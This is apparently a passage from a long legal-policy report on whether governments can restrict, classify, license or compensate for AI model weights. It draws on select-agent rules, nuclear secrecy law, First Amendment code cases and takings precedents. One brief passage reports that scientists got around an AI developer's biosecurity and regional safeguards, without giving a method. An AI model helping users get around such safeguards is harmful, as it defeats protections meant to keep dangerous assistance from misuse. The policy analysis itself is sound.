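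A review every two years would be far too slow, because at the pace AISI measured, open models could match a newly dangerous closed model long before the next review. Delisting should also be quick, because once foreign developers have published equally capable models, the registration rules burden American holders but contain very little.

### Models that are already public

Adding a published model to the list would make everyone who knowingly kept a copy an offender. Pathogen law avoids a similar problem by exempting agents in nature that nobody has collected. That exemption has no equivalent for weights, because every copy is on somebody's machine.

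The programme's rule for unexpected finds is the nearest precedent. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent in a patient's sample must report the finding, then register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. The law could likewise give people who had downloaded a newly listed model a deadline to register or delete it. (Whether the government would owe them compensation is a separate question.) Law-abiding companies and American platforms would comply, but officials could not check everyone else's private drives.

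Laboratories can lose track of even physical samples. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus found smallpox virus that had been there since the 1950s. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would add a duty to report such discoveries. Unlike a forgotten vial, which is in one place, a forgotten backup of a model may be on several servers, and an automated system may have made more copies since.

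A possession rule would therefore be most useful for a model that only its developer has, and it would be a mistake to judge the rule by whether it could recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

### Vetting the users

The draft exempts people who use a listed model through the developer's service. Without this exemption, the FBI would have to check everyone who asks a popular chatbot a question, compared with fewer than 9,000 people for pathogens. But a customer can misuse a model without having a copy of it.

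*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system for vetting the users of biological AI tools, which design proteins or predict their structure. It argues that filters on keywords and outputs are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so providers should check who their users are. The system is modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their customers to prevent money laundering.

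This would be more practical than FBI checks on the general public, particularly for specialised tools with few users. But a professional affiliation doesn't guarantee that someone will follow the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic reported working scientists getting around its biosecurity safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. Anthropic did not allege that they intended harm.

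### Genome sequences are a closer analogy

Weights are more like a pathogen's genome sequence than a vial of the pathogen, because weights and sequences are both information that a computer can store and copy perfectly. The select-agent rules don't control published sequences. The reconstructed 1918 influenza virus is a select agent, but anyone can look up its sequence in a public database.

The rules cover some genetic material in physical form, such as nucleic acids that can produce certain infectious viruses, but not the genetic information used to make it. In 2024, laboratories reported identifying genomic material from Eastern equine encephalitis virus 338 times.

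That line makes sense only if turning information into a molecule is difficult, and it has become easier. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA. Still, their work took expertise and a laboratory, and a company that makes DNA can refuse a suspicious order. Someone with a file of weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run it, though for a large model that may mean renting one from a company that can also refuse.

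The analogy therefore supports two opposite conclusions. A critic could say that if the government leaves the 1918 flu sequence in a public database, it should not control a file of numbers. A supporter could answer that weights need more control than a sequence because they are closer to a finished tool. The supporter's argument is stronger for a model that can attack networks by itself. A model that is dangerous because of its biological advice is more like the sequence, since the user still needs a laboratory.

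Pannu (2025) told Congress that the White House science office should develop a targeted framework for controlling biological data. She also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have authority to define the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose risks to society, so that officials can focus tests and safeguards on them. That definition would supply something like the list in the draft, but she did not propose copying the rest of the select-agent system.

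### Who has proposed this for AI?

Few writers have tried to apply these rules to model weights. Anderson-Samways and Acharya make the fullest case, calling the American and Canadian systems a good precedent because they require a licence at the research stage but only for high-risk work. They also think the American programme shows that federal inspectors can understand a difficult technical field, though they expect governments to find AI specialists harder to hire. Their evidence includes interviews with three former CDC officials who worked on the programme and may think better of it than staff at the laboratories they inspected do.

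LawAI, a legal think tank, considered whether the health department could use its existing powers to license AI models that could help someone make a select agent. The 2002 act requires the department to set security measures that keep select agents from terrorists, and on an extremely broad reading, those measures might include such licences. LawAI thought the department was unlikely to try this, and noted that the department's existing rules under that provision deal only with transfers of the agents themselves. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of its own powers since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024.

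LawAI discusses another route through the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly help someone develop a biological weapon. The government could ask a court to block a model's release on the ground that publishing it would be such help. No court has accepted this theory, and a developer that publishes a model for general use doesn't ordinarily know that a particular person will make a weapon with it. Neither law would cover a model whose only dangerous capability was breaking into computers. Congress would have to pass a new act to apply the draft to all hazardous weights.

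## Could weights be classified or placed under a secrecy order?

The US government can classify the weights of a model that a company makes for it, but it has no general power to classify weights that a company makes for itself. It can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a developer can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. Only nuclear law makes information secret regardless of who produced it, and a model that breaks into computer networks falls outside that law. Congress could pass a similar law for AI that would bind owners before they released anything, but a company could hardly obey it while serving the same model to millions of people.

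### Ordinary classification

Presidents set the general rules on classification by executive order. The current order, Executive Order 13526, lets designated officials classify information whose disclosure could damage national security. It applies only to information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it.

Weights that a developer trains for its own business usually meet none of these conditions. In an earlier order, the White House defined "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the current order keeps that definition. Regulating a company is therefore not enough to give the government "control" of its information, and Claude's weights fall outside the definition because no agency originated them.

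A developer can bring weights under the order by working for the government. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of commercial models on military secrets in accredited data centres. Officials could classify the weights of a copy that might reveal those secrets, while the company kept selling the public version.

Putting weights on a classified network doesn't make every copy secret. In 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked cases with an armed escort, because the laboratory's supercomputer has no connection to the internet. OpenAI's other customers could still use o3. A developer that wants none of its weights classified can turn down government work.

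### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work too. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies any application that raises security concerns. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and any claim to compensation, and risks up to two years in prison. The applicant also can't get around the order by filing an international application, because the patent office won't forward one, according to the Federal Register (2025).

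The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Many orders cover work that the government paid for, but the Federation reports that 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 were "John Doe" orders, which bind private inventors when the government has no property interest in their work. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these orders might violate free-speech law, but knew of no inventor who had challenged one on that ground.

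The act gives inventors a right to seek compensation. Once the patent office has told an inventor that it would grant the patent if not for the order, the inventor can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage and for any government use of the invention. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, if the Navy thinks $8 million is fair and the inventor wants $20 million, the Navy can pay up to $6 million and the inventor can ask a court for another $14 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2010) describes a second route, in which the inventor skips the agency and sues in the Court of Federal Claims. The U.S. Code allows this once the patent has issued. Either way, the inventor has to prove actual damage, which is difficult for someone who was forbidden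 to look for buyers.

Secrecy orders are a poor tool for containing weights because they apply only to inventions in patent applications. A developer might apply to patent a new training method, and an order could then stop it from publishing the method. But weights are probably not patentable, and a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets files no application for an order to cover.

### How nuclear law displaced private property

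Congress went much further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissile material in the country, with compensation for the previous owners. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing that material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. In 1954 Congress narrowed the bar to weapons. An inventor who couldn't get a patent could apply to the Atomic Energy Commission for an award. *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a page by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, still lists the nuclear patent rules among the security exceptions in American law.

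The 1954 act also let companies build reactors under a government licence, though they had to lease their fuel from the government. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel. The government still decided who could possess fissile material and how they had to guard it, so strict controls on a dangerous item don't require the state to own it. Similarly, Congress could restrict a model's weights while the developer still owned them.

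The nuclear acts also created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. Unlike other classified information, it doesn't have to belong to the government, and no official has to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the information is secret from the moment it is created, even if a student works it out alone. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

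Zhang and Henderson think the same rule could make a model's weights secret. If a user could extract a bomb design from an open-weight model, the weights, or the part of them that holds the design, might be Restricted Data. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer containing the design would qualify. This distinction makes practical sense, but no court has adopted it.

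LawAI suggests that the Energy Department could go further and require a permit for any model that fails certain safety tests, on the ground that the model could probably produce Restricted Data. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely without new legislation. Free-speech law might forbid it, and the government would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the information would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. A permit requirement based on nuclear secrecy would also be a poor fit for a model whose only danger is that it can attack hospital networks.

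### The *Progressive* case

The government tested its power over Restricted Data in 1979 by suing to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had researched it by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees and studying public material. The government conceded that much of the information was already public, but argued that the article would be the first to disclose certain concepts together. Judge Robert Warren, with some reluctance, forbade publication while the case continued.

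The order lasted about six months. That September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published the article. No higher court decided whether the Restricted Data rules can lawfully stop a publisher.

An injunction against publishing weights might work better than the 1979 injunction against Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Anyone with enough knowledge of physics and patience could have repeated Morland's research, but repeating an expensive training run takes thousands of chips. But a leak during the lawsuit would do more damage, because a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium to build a bomb, while someone who downloads a model that can attack networks needs only a computer to run it.

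The case might also lead developers to test their models less, or to say less about what they find, because they think it is safer. According to Zhang and Henderson, the judge seemed to infer from the danger of the information that the magazine had reason to believe its article could harm the country. Developers regularly warn that their models may soon help people build weapons, and prosecutors could cite those warnings to show that they had reason to expect harm. A new law could reduce this problem by protecting developers that report their results to the government.

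### What Congress would have to enact

Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that no agency has authority to classify private AI research. Courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a major economic or political question. Mark and Scher also reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute, because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as the best precedent for a new law. Mark (2025) presents a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point for further work, so the proposal is best read as an outline.

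Adapting that outline to weights as well as research, a statute would need to do the following:

1. Define what is secret. Nuclear law names a subject, but "AI research" would cover most of a computer science department. For weights, Congress could use the same test of hazardous ability as the draft possession rule. For research, it would have to describe particular methods without giving them away.
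2. Name an agency and expressly allow it to classify work that the government neither paid for nor owns.
3. Exempt the agency from ordinary rulemaking. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. That is already seven or eight months, before counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments.
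4. Provide penalties and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a threatened disclosure. A secret label isn't enough. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing them in 1971.
5. Set a test for declassification. The 1954 act allows it when publication would pose no "undue risk" to national defence.

An existing exemption for military and foreign affairs might shorten the rulemaking, but Mark and Scher want Congress to write the exemptions into the statute. They also want a separate requirement for permission to release a model, and would use classification mainly for research findings. This division is sensible because a regulator can forbid publishing a model's weights while customers still use the model, but once a training method is public, another laboratory can use it to build its own model.

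Congress would also have to decide whether to pay developers for lost sales. For comparison, the U.S. Code's *Patent application disclosures* requires the government to pay compensation if it gives another country Restricted Data from a private patent application.

### A classified laboratory

Staff who handle classified information need security clearances. Investigators examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, a much broader review than the FBI's check on people who work with select agents. Clearances are also generally limited to citizens. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not stop permanent residents from using its models, but classifying the weights would generally bar them, and engineers on temporary visas, from working with the weights.

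Officials divide the most sensitive information into compartments and admit only cleared employees who need it for their work. One team might know how the developer prepared the training data, and another how it made the model good at long tasks. Dividing the information this way would limit what one thief could take. It would also make it harder for safety researchers to trace a strange behaviour to its cause, since they might need access to several compartments.

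The work would move to secure facilities, where staff leave their phones outside and computers have no ordinary connection to the internet. That is a serious problem for a company serving millions of people, because its weights have to be on machines that receive users' questions. The company could withdraw the model, or Congress could allow a guarded connection that lets questions in and unclassified answers out. People couldn't review millions of answers a day, so software would have to decide which ones contained secrets. An imitator could still distil the model from the answers that got through.

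Classification is therefore more practical for a model built for a few cleared users, such as military hackers. Even Project Glasswing would be hard to run with a classified model, since each partner would need cleared staff and a secure place to work.

### Gains and costs of secrecy

Classification would restrain employees as well as owners, and it would apply before a model is released. A researcher could still join a rival, as he can under trade secret law, but he would commit a crime if he told his new colleagues a classified method. The owner could not free him from this duty of secrecy.

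Keeping one result secret can matter. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists withheld a finding that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. According to a history quoted by Mark and Scher, German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But the physicists withheld the result voluntarily, and the German programme had other problems too. Security clearances don't stop every leak. Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Air National Guard, posted secret assessments of the war in Ukraine on the chat service Discord, where they circulated in 2023.

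Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find a developer's mistakes. University researchers could no longer test a classified model, and foreign bodies such as Britain's AISI would probably need an agreement between governments. Outsiders already can't tell whether the White House's testing framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, because the framework hasn't been published, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves most people with little say and allows little public debate.

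Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy on the grounds that early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could be strategically valuable. This is a good reason to hide a working exploit, but a weaker one for hiding which models the government tests and what counts as failing.

Developers would also lose researchers, because those who can't get a clearance, or who want to publish, can join a laboratory abroad. The nuclear weapons laboratories have recruited good physicists for decades despite the secrecy, but physicists who want to design bombs have few other places to work.

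An American secrecy law wouldn't bind that laboratory. If it published an equally capable model, a law copied exactly from the nuclear rules would treat the downloaded weights as secret, regardless of who made them. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its own breach, which might have been a crime under such a law. Congress could exclude weights that are already public, and declassify an American model once people could download an equally capable one. But at the pace AISI measured, the American model might be due for declassification before a newly hired engineer received a top-secret clearance, which often takes more than six months.

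## Does free-speech law limit these controls?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits some of these controls but probably doesn't rule out any of them. A requirement to get a government licence before publishing weights is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, and it would also do the most to stop an owner from releasing a dangerous model. Courts haven't settled whether weights are speech. Even if they are, a licensing law with clear criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision and quick access to a judge would have a good chance of surviving.

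### Speech first, then the test

A court would first decide whether the law restricts speech. The First Amendment covers written music and flag-burning as well as words, because people use them to express something. If publishing a weights file isn't speech, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict it, and preventing cyberattacks is clearly one.

If publishing the file is speech, the test depends on why the government restricts it.

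| Kind of law | Example | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral: the reason for the law has nothing to do with the message | A ban on loudspeakers at night | Intermediate scrutiny: the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to |
| Content-based: the law singles out a topic or an opinion | A ban on leaflets about abortion | Strict scrutiny: the interest is compelling and the law is narrowly tailored to it |

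The government often wins under intermediate scrutiny and usually loses under strict scrutiny.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or permit requirements that stop expression before it occurs. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in the *Progressive* case found that an article on the hydrogen bomb met this standard. A developer's safety test results would rarely meet it, because they show what a model can do, and any damage would depend on what other people later do with it.

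### The cases on computer code

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography book and a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but refused the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but ruled against Karn under intermediate scrutiny, because the government was worried about people using the disk to encrypt messages, not about the ideas on it. The appeals court sent the case back the next year without deciding the speech question, after the President had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department.

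The State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that source code was speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly excluded object code, the version that computers run, from its ruling. It also held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials could delay some decisions indefinitely and no court could review a refusal.

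The *Bernstein* opinion, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The larger group never ruled, because the government settled and let Bernstein post his work.

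Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a government licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but it didn't strike down the licence requirement. It said a court should apply intermediate scrutiny and take the code's function into account, and it sent the case back because the export rules had changed.

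*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted it online. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post it or knowingly link to copies. The court reasoned that the order was content-neutral because it targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and only incidentally restricted expression.

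*Junger* and *Corley* are still good law, and both let the government regulate what code does. *Corley* is the closer precedent for model weights because anyone who downloaded DeCSS could use it without understanding how it worked, and copies could spread worldwide almost instantly.

### Are weights like source code?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the programs that engineers write to train and run a model, because engineers also read and discuss them. They don't think it protects the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper. Its plans are used to communicate ideas among architects and builders, but the Constitution doesn't protect its elevator shafts and fire exits.

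Rozenshtein agrees, pointing out that even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by looking at them. He borrows an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, every object in the world would be speech too.

Model weights could be protected speech even though people can't read them. People can't read the raw output of a seismograph either, yet scientists share it to communicate findings, and researchers study weights to learn how models work. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, which is a better reason than unreadability for treating weights differently from data.

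Others would give weights much more protection. A commentary in Lawfare argues that strict scrutiny should apply to language models because they are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech". The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, says that export controls on language models deprive activists and ordinary users of tools they need to communicate. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains limits on both publishing and using open models. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, told NTIA more cautiously that the government might need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the amendment.

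The best argument for protection is based on the rights of people who use the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. He thinks that a ban on weights could similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model, but that most users don't need the weights themselves because they reach models through the cloud. This answer is less convincing for someone who needs a private or modified model that no cloud company offers. He also accepts that a developer might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

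Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. That is prudent, because if Congress leaves out safeguards that the courts require, a judge may strike down the law, and developers could then publish the models that Congress wanted to hold back. Safeguards that the courts turn out not to require would only make officials work faster and explain themselves better.

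### National security after *TikTok v. Garland*

A developer challenging a control would probably argue that the danger is speculative. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) makes that argument harder to win. Congress had barred American companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. The government's reasons were that China could collect data on some 170 million American users and could secretly manipulate what they saw.

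The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because of the first reason, which was unrelated to the content of anyone's videos. The Court deferred to the government's forecast that China might misuse the data and didn't require proof that China had already done so.

A law that restricts models because they can break into computer networks resembles the part of the TikTok law that the Court relied on, but one that restricted models because of the political opinions in their answers would face strict scrutiny. Officials would also have to keep politics out of enforcement. If they cleared every hazardous model except one whose developer had criticised the President, a court might doubt that hacking was their only concern.

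The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. Congress had studied TikTok for years before it passed the law, whereas Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic did not explain why its restrictions were necessary. The TikTok law also did not require anyone to get permission before publishing, so the ruling did not change the law on prior restraints.

Restrictions on a model's biology capabilities are harder for the government to defend than restrictions on hacking. When a model attacks a network by itself, the government can say that it is regulating what the software does. But the danger of a model explaining how to make a pathogen comes from what a person learns by reading the answer, so restricting that answer looks more like a content-based restriction on speech.

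Mark and Scher think the government could still win such a case. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts. The Court didn't require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But the ban covered only help that people gave under a group's direction or in coordination with it, and left them free to speak independently. A developer that posts weights publicly isn't coordinating with a terrorist group, so *Holder* supports a ban on helping particular dangerous recipients more than it supports a ban on publication.

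### Applying the tests to four measures

A ban on sending weights to named buyers is the easiest control to defend against a free-speech challenge. It restricts a transfer to a recipient whom the government has reason to fear, and the owner can still describe the model to anyone. The American export controls on weights also left owners free to publish them. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the exclusion for published software codifies First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion let owners escape the controls by publishing, but it also protected the controls from a free-speech challenge.

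If weights are speech, requiring a permit to publish them is a prior restraint. Supporters could argue that the requirement depends on what the model can do, as the restriction in *Corley* depended on what the program could do. But a judge considered Corley's case before ordering him to take the program down, while a permit requirement would bar every covered developer from publishing until an official had decided.

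A ban on possession applies even to people who have published nothing. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene films at home, but in 1990 it let Ohio ban the possession of child sexual abuse images because of the harm to children. If weights are speech, the government would have to show a comparable reason for banning them from people's private drives. The draft rule modelled on select agents would be easier to defend than an outright ban, because universities and companies could register and keep the weights. But its transfer clause would still forbid publication to unregistered people, and a court would probably test that clause as a restriction on publishing.

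A limit on remote access restricts people's access to a model's answers rather than its weights, and the answers look much more like speech. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the answers should be protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever the source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails, as social-media companies do when they choose which posts to show.

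Salib argues that a model's answers are not protected speech because they express neither the user's thoughts nor the developer's, so no protected speaker is communicating anything. But he accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less stringently, to rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. A limit on access to a model would therefore face some scrutiny whether or not its answers are protected speech.

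The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been a good test of whether free-speech law limits these controls. The newsletter essay *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes critics who called it "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". The letter required a government licence to send the models abroad or give foreigners access to them. But foreigners living in the United States generally have free-speech rights too, and Americans lost access in practice. A narrower order, requiring Anthropic to block help with exploits while it fixed the safeguard, would have burdened far less speech.

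### What a permit to publish would need

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the main precedent for permits. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors could hold up a film for too long before a judge considered the case. Under *Freedman*, a system of censorship needs three safeguards:

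- The censor has to go to court to block the film, and has to prove there that the Constitution doesn't protect it.
- Before the court rules, any restraint can last only for a short, fixed period and can only preserve the status quo.
- The court has to decide promptly.

For weights, a law might give the agency 30 days after receiving the file and the developer's test results to either allow publication or ask a judge for an injunction. The weights would stay private until the judge decided, and the agency would have to prove that the model had a listed ability once testers removed its safeguards. A short freeze suits weights because the developer can still publish afterwards. The main difficulty is the deadline, since an understaffed agency might have to sue before it had enough evidence.

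Not every permit needs all three safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system needs only adequate standards and effective review by a court. A permit requirement based on a model's hacking ability might qualify as content-neutral, but Congress couldn't be sure a court would agree.

Under either precedent, the White House would have trouble making its current testing programme compulsory. The programme's criteria are secret, so a developer whose model failed couldn't tell whether officials had applied the standard or had acted out of dislike for the company. Congress could publish the level of ability that triggers a refusal, keep the details of particular exploits classified, and let a judge review the classified details in private.

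Existing export law is a weak basis for requiring a permit to publish. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. If Commerce narrowed its definition of "published" to control first uploads, a developer could challenge the change on the grounds that succeeded before the *Bernstein* panel. A new statute with its own deadlines and court review would be a safer basis.

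European law is more flexible, because the European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict expression when the restriction is necessary and proportionate for purposes including national security. Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating free speech, so Z.ai or Moonshot would have no comparable way to challenge a refusal.

### When the owner asks for the order

An owner's trade secret lawsuit can restrict speech too, because a judge who forbids someone to publish a secret is using the state's power. The leading case also involved DeCSS. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the copy protection, sued Andrew Bunner and others for posting the program, claiming that it contained trade secrets.

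In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that an injunction wouldn't violate the First Amendment if the association's trade secret claim was sound. The court reasoned that the injunction was content-neutral because it protected the association's property and had nothing to do with Bunner's views. It also wasn't an unlawful prior restraint, because it responded to his alleged misconduct in publishing a secret that he had reason to know someone had obtained improperly. The court added that the technical details contributed nothing to public debate.

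Bunner won in the end, when a lower court lifted the injunction in 2004 because so many people had already copied the program that it was probably no longer secret. The First Amendment would not have protected him, but the spread of the file did, and the spread of leaked weights would likewise protect many people who downloaded them.

Some judges have been more willing than others to restrain a publisher. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting Ford's confidential documents on his website. The judge thought Ford could probably prove that Lane had violated trade secret law, but still regarded an order against him as a prior restraint. Someone who posted stolen weights could cite that decision and claim to be exposing a dangerous model. The owner could answer that the poster can warn the public without giving everyone a copy of the model.

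The state can't rely on the reasoning in *Bunner* when the developer that owns a model wants to publish it. The developer has broken no duty of secrecy and taken nobody's property, so the state has to justify the restriction by the danger to other people. It would also need evidence from the developer it is trying to restrict, which usually knows most about what an unreleased model can do. A permit law could deal with this by making the developer submit its test results before the deadline starts to run.

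## When must a government pay for restricting or seizing a model?

The US government would almost certainly owe compensation if it seized a closed model for its own use, and probably would if it forced the owner to publish secret weights. It would rarely owe anything for stopping the owner from exporting or publishing the weights. The hardest case is an order to delete a valuable model, which no court has considered.

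The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". An owner with a large claim against the federal government normally has to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts have no reason to block a taking if the owner can get paid afterwards. So a federal control could stay in force and the weights could stay private while the owner and the government argued over compensation.

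### Are weights property?

The developer must first show that it owned something the Takings Clause protects. Its best precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could use one company's data to assess a rival's product and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that data protected as a trade secret under state law is private property. The owner's interest is mainly the right to exclude others, and disclosing the secret destroys that right.

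Closed weights very likely qualify on this reasoning. Musser notes that some scholars have criticised the Court for treating information as constitutional property. The Court has not decided another trade-secret takings case since 1984, but it still cites *Monsanto* favourably.

It is less clear that the Takings Clause protects patents. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit held that a company could not bring a takings claim over the government's alleged use of its patented process for making carbon-fibre sheets, but the same court reopened the case in 2012 and left the constitutional question undecided. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that an agency can cancel, but declined to decide whether the clause covers them. This doubt matters little to patent owners when the government uses an invention, because a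 separate statute lets them sue for reasonable compensation. It matters even less to developers, since patents probably don't cover weights.

A leak would weaken a developer's takings claim as well as its claims against downloaders, because once trade secret protection has lapsed, the developer may have little property left for the government to take.

### The tests for a taking

An owner's claim to compensation is strongest when the government takes the property itself. In one season, a federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over 47% of their crop. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that the government must pay for personal property it appropriates just as it must pay for land.

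Owners have a much harder case for compensation when the government restricts how they use their property but lets them keep it. An exception is *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned him from building houses on them. The Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade that use. But the Court also said that owners of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is manufacture or sale. Model weights are not land, so a developer may not be able to rely on *Lucas* even if a restriction makes its weights worthless.

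Courts judge most other restrictions under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it. The city refused permission, and the Court held that it didn't have to pay. Judges weigh three factors:

- how much the regulation costs the owner;
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested;
- the character of the government's action, which counts against the government when it resembles a physical seizure.

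The first factor depends on what counts as the whole property. If the government bans a $10 billion model from a developer worth $200 billion, the developer loses 100% of the model's value but 5% of the company's. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a case about two adjoining lots, the Supreme Court told judges to ask what a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat as one property. The government would probably argue that a developer's models are a single business, because one research programme produces them all and customers move from one model to the next.

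### Losses that courts have let owners bear

In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking without requiring the city to compensate J. C. Hadacheck, who made bricks from the clay on his land. The city had grown around the land before banning brickmaking in the area. The land was worth $800,000 for brickmaking but, he said, only $60,000 for anything else, a loss of 92.5%. The same percentage loss would reduce the value of a $10 billion model to $750 million. The case predates the *Penn Central* test, so a modern judge wouldn't have to accept so large a loss without compensation, but governments still cite it.

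The Court had already relied on danger to the public in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). After Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol, a brewery's value fell from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. The Court held that a state doesn't take property by forbidding a use that its legislature has validly found harmful to public health, morals or safety.

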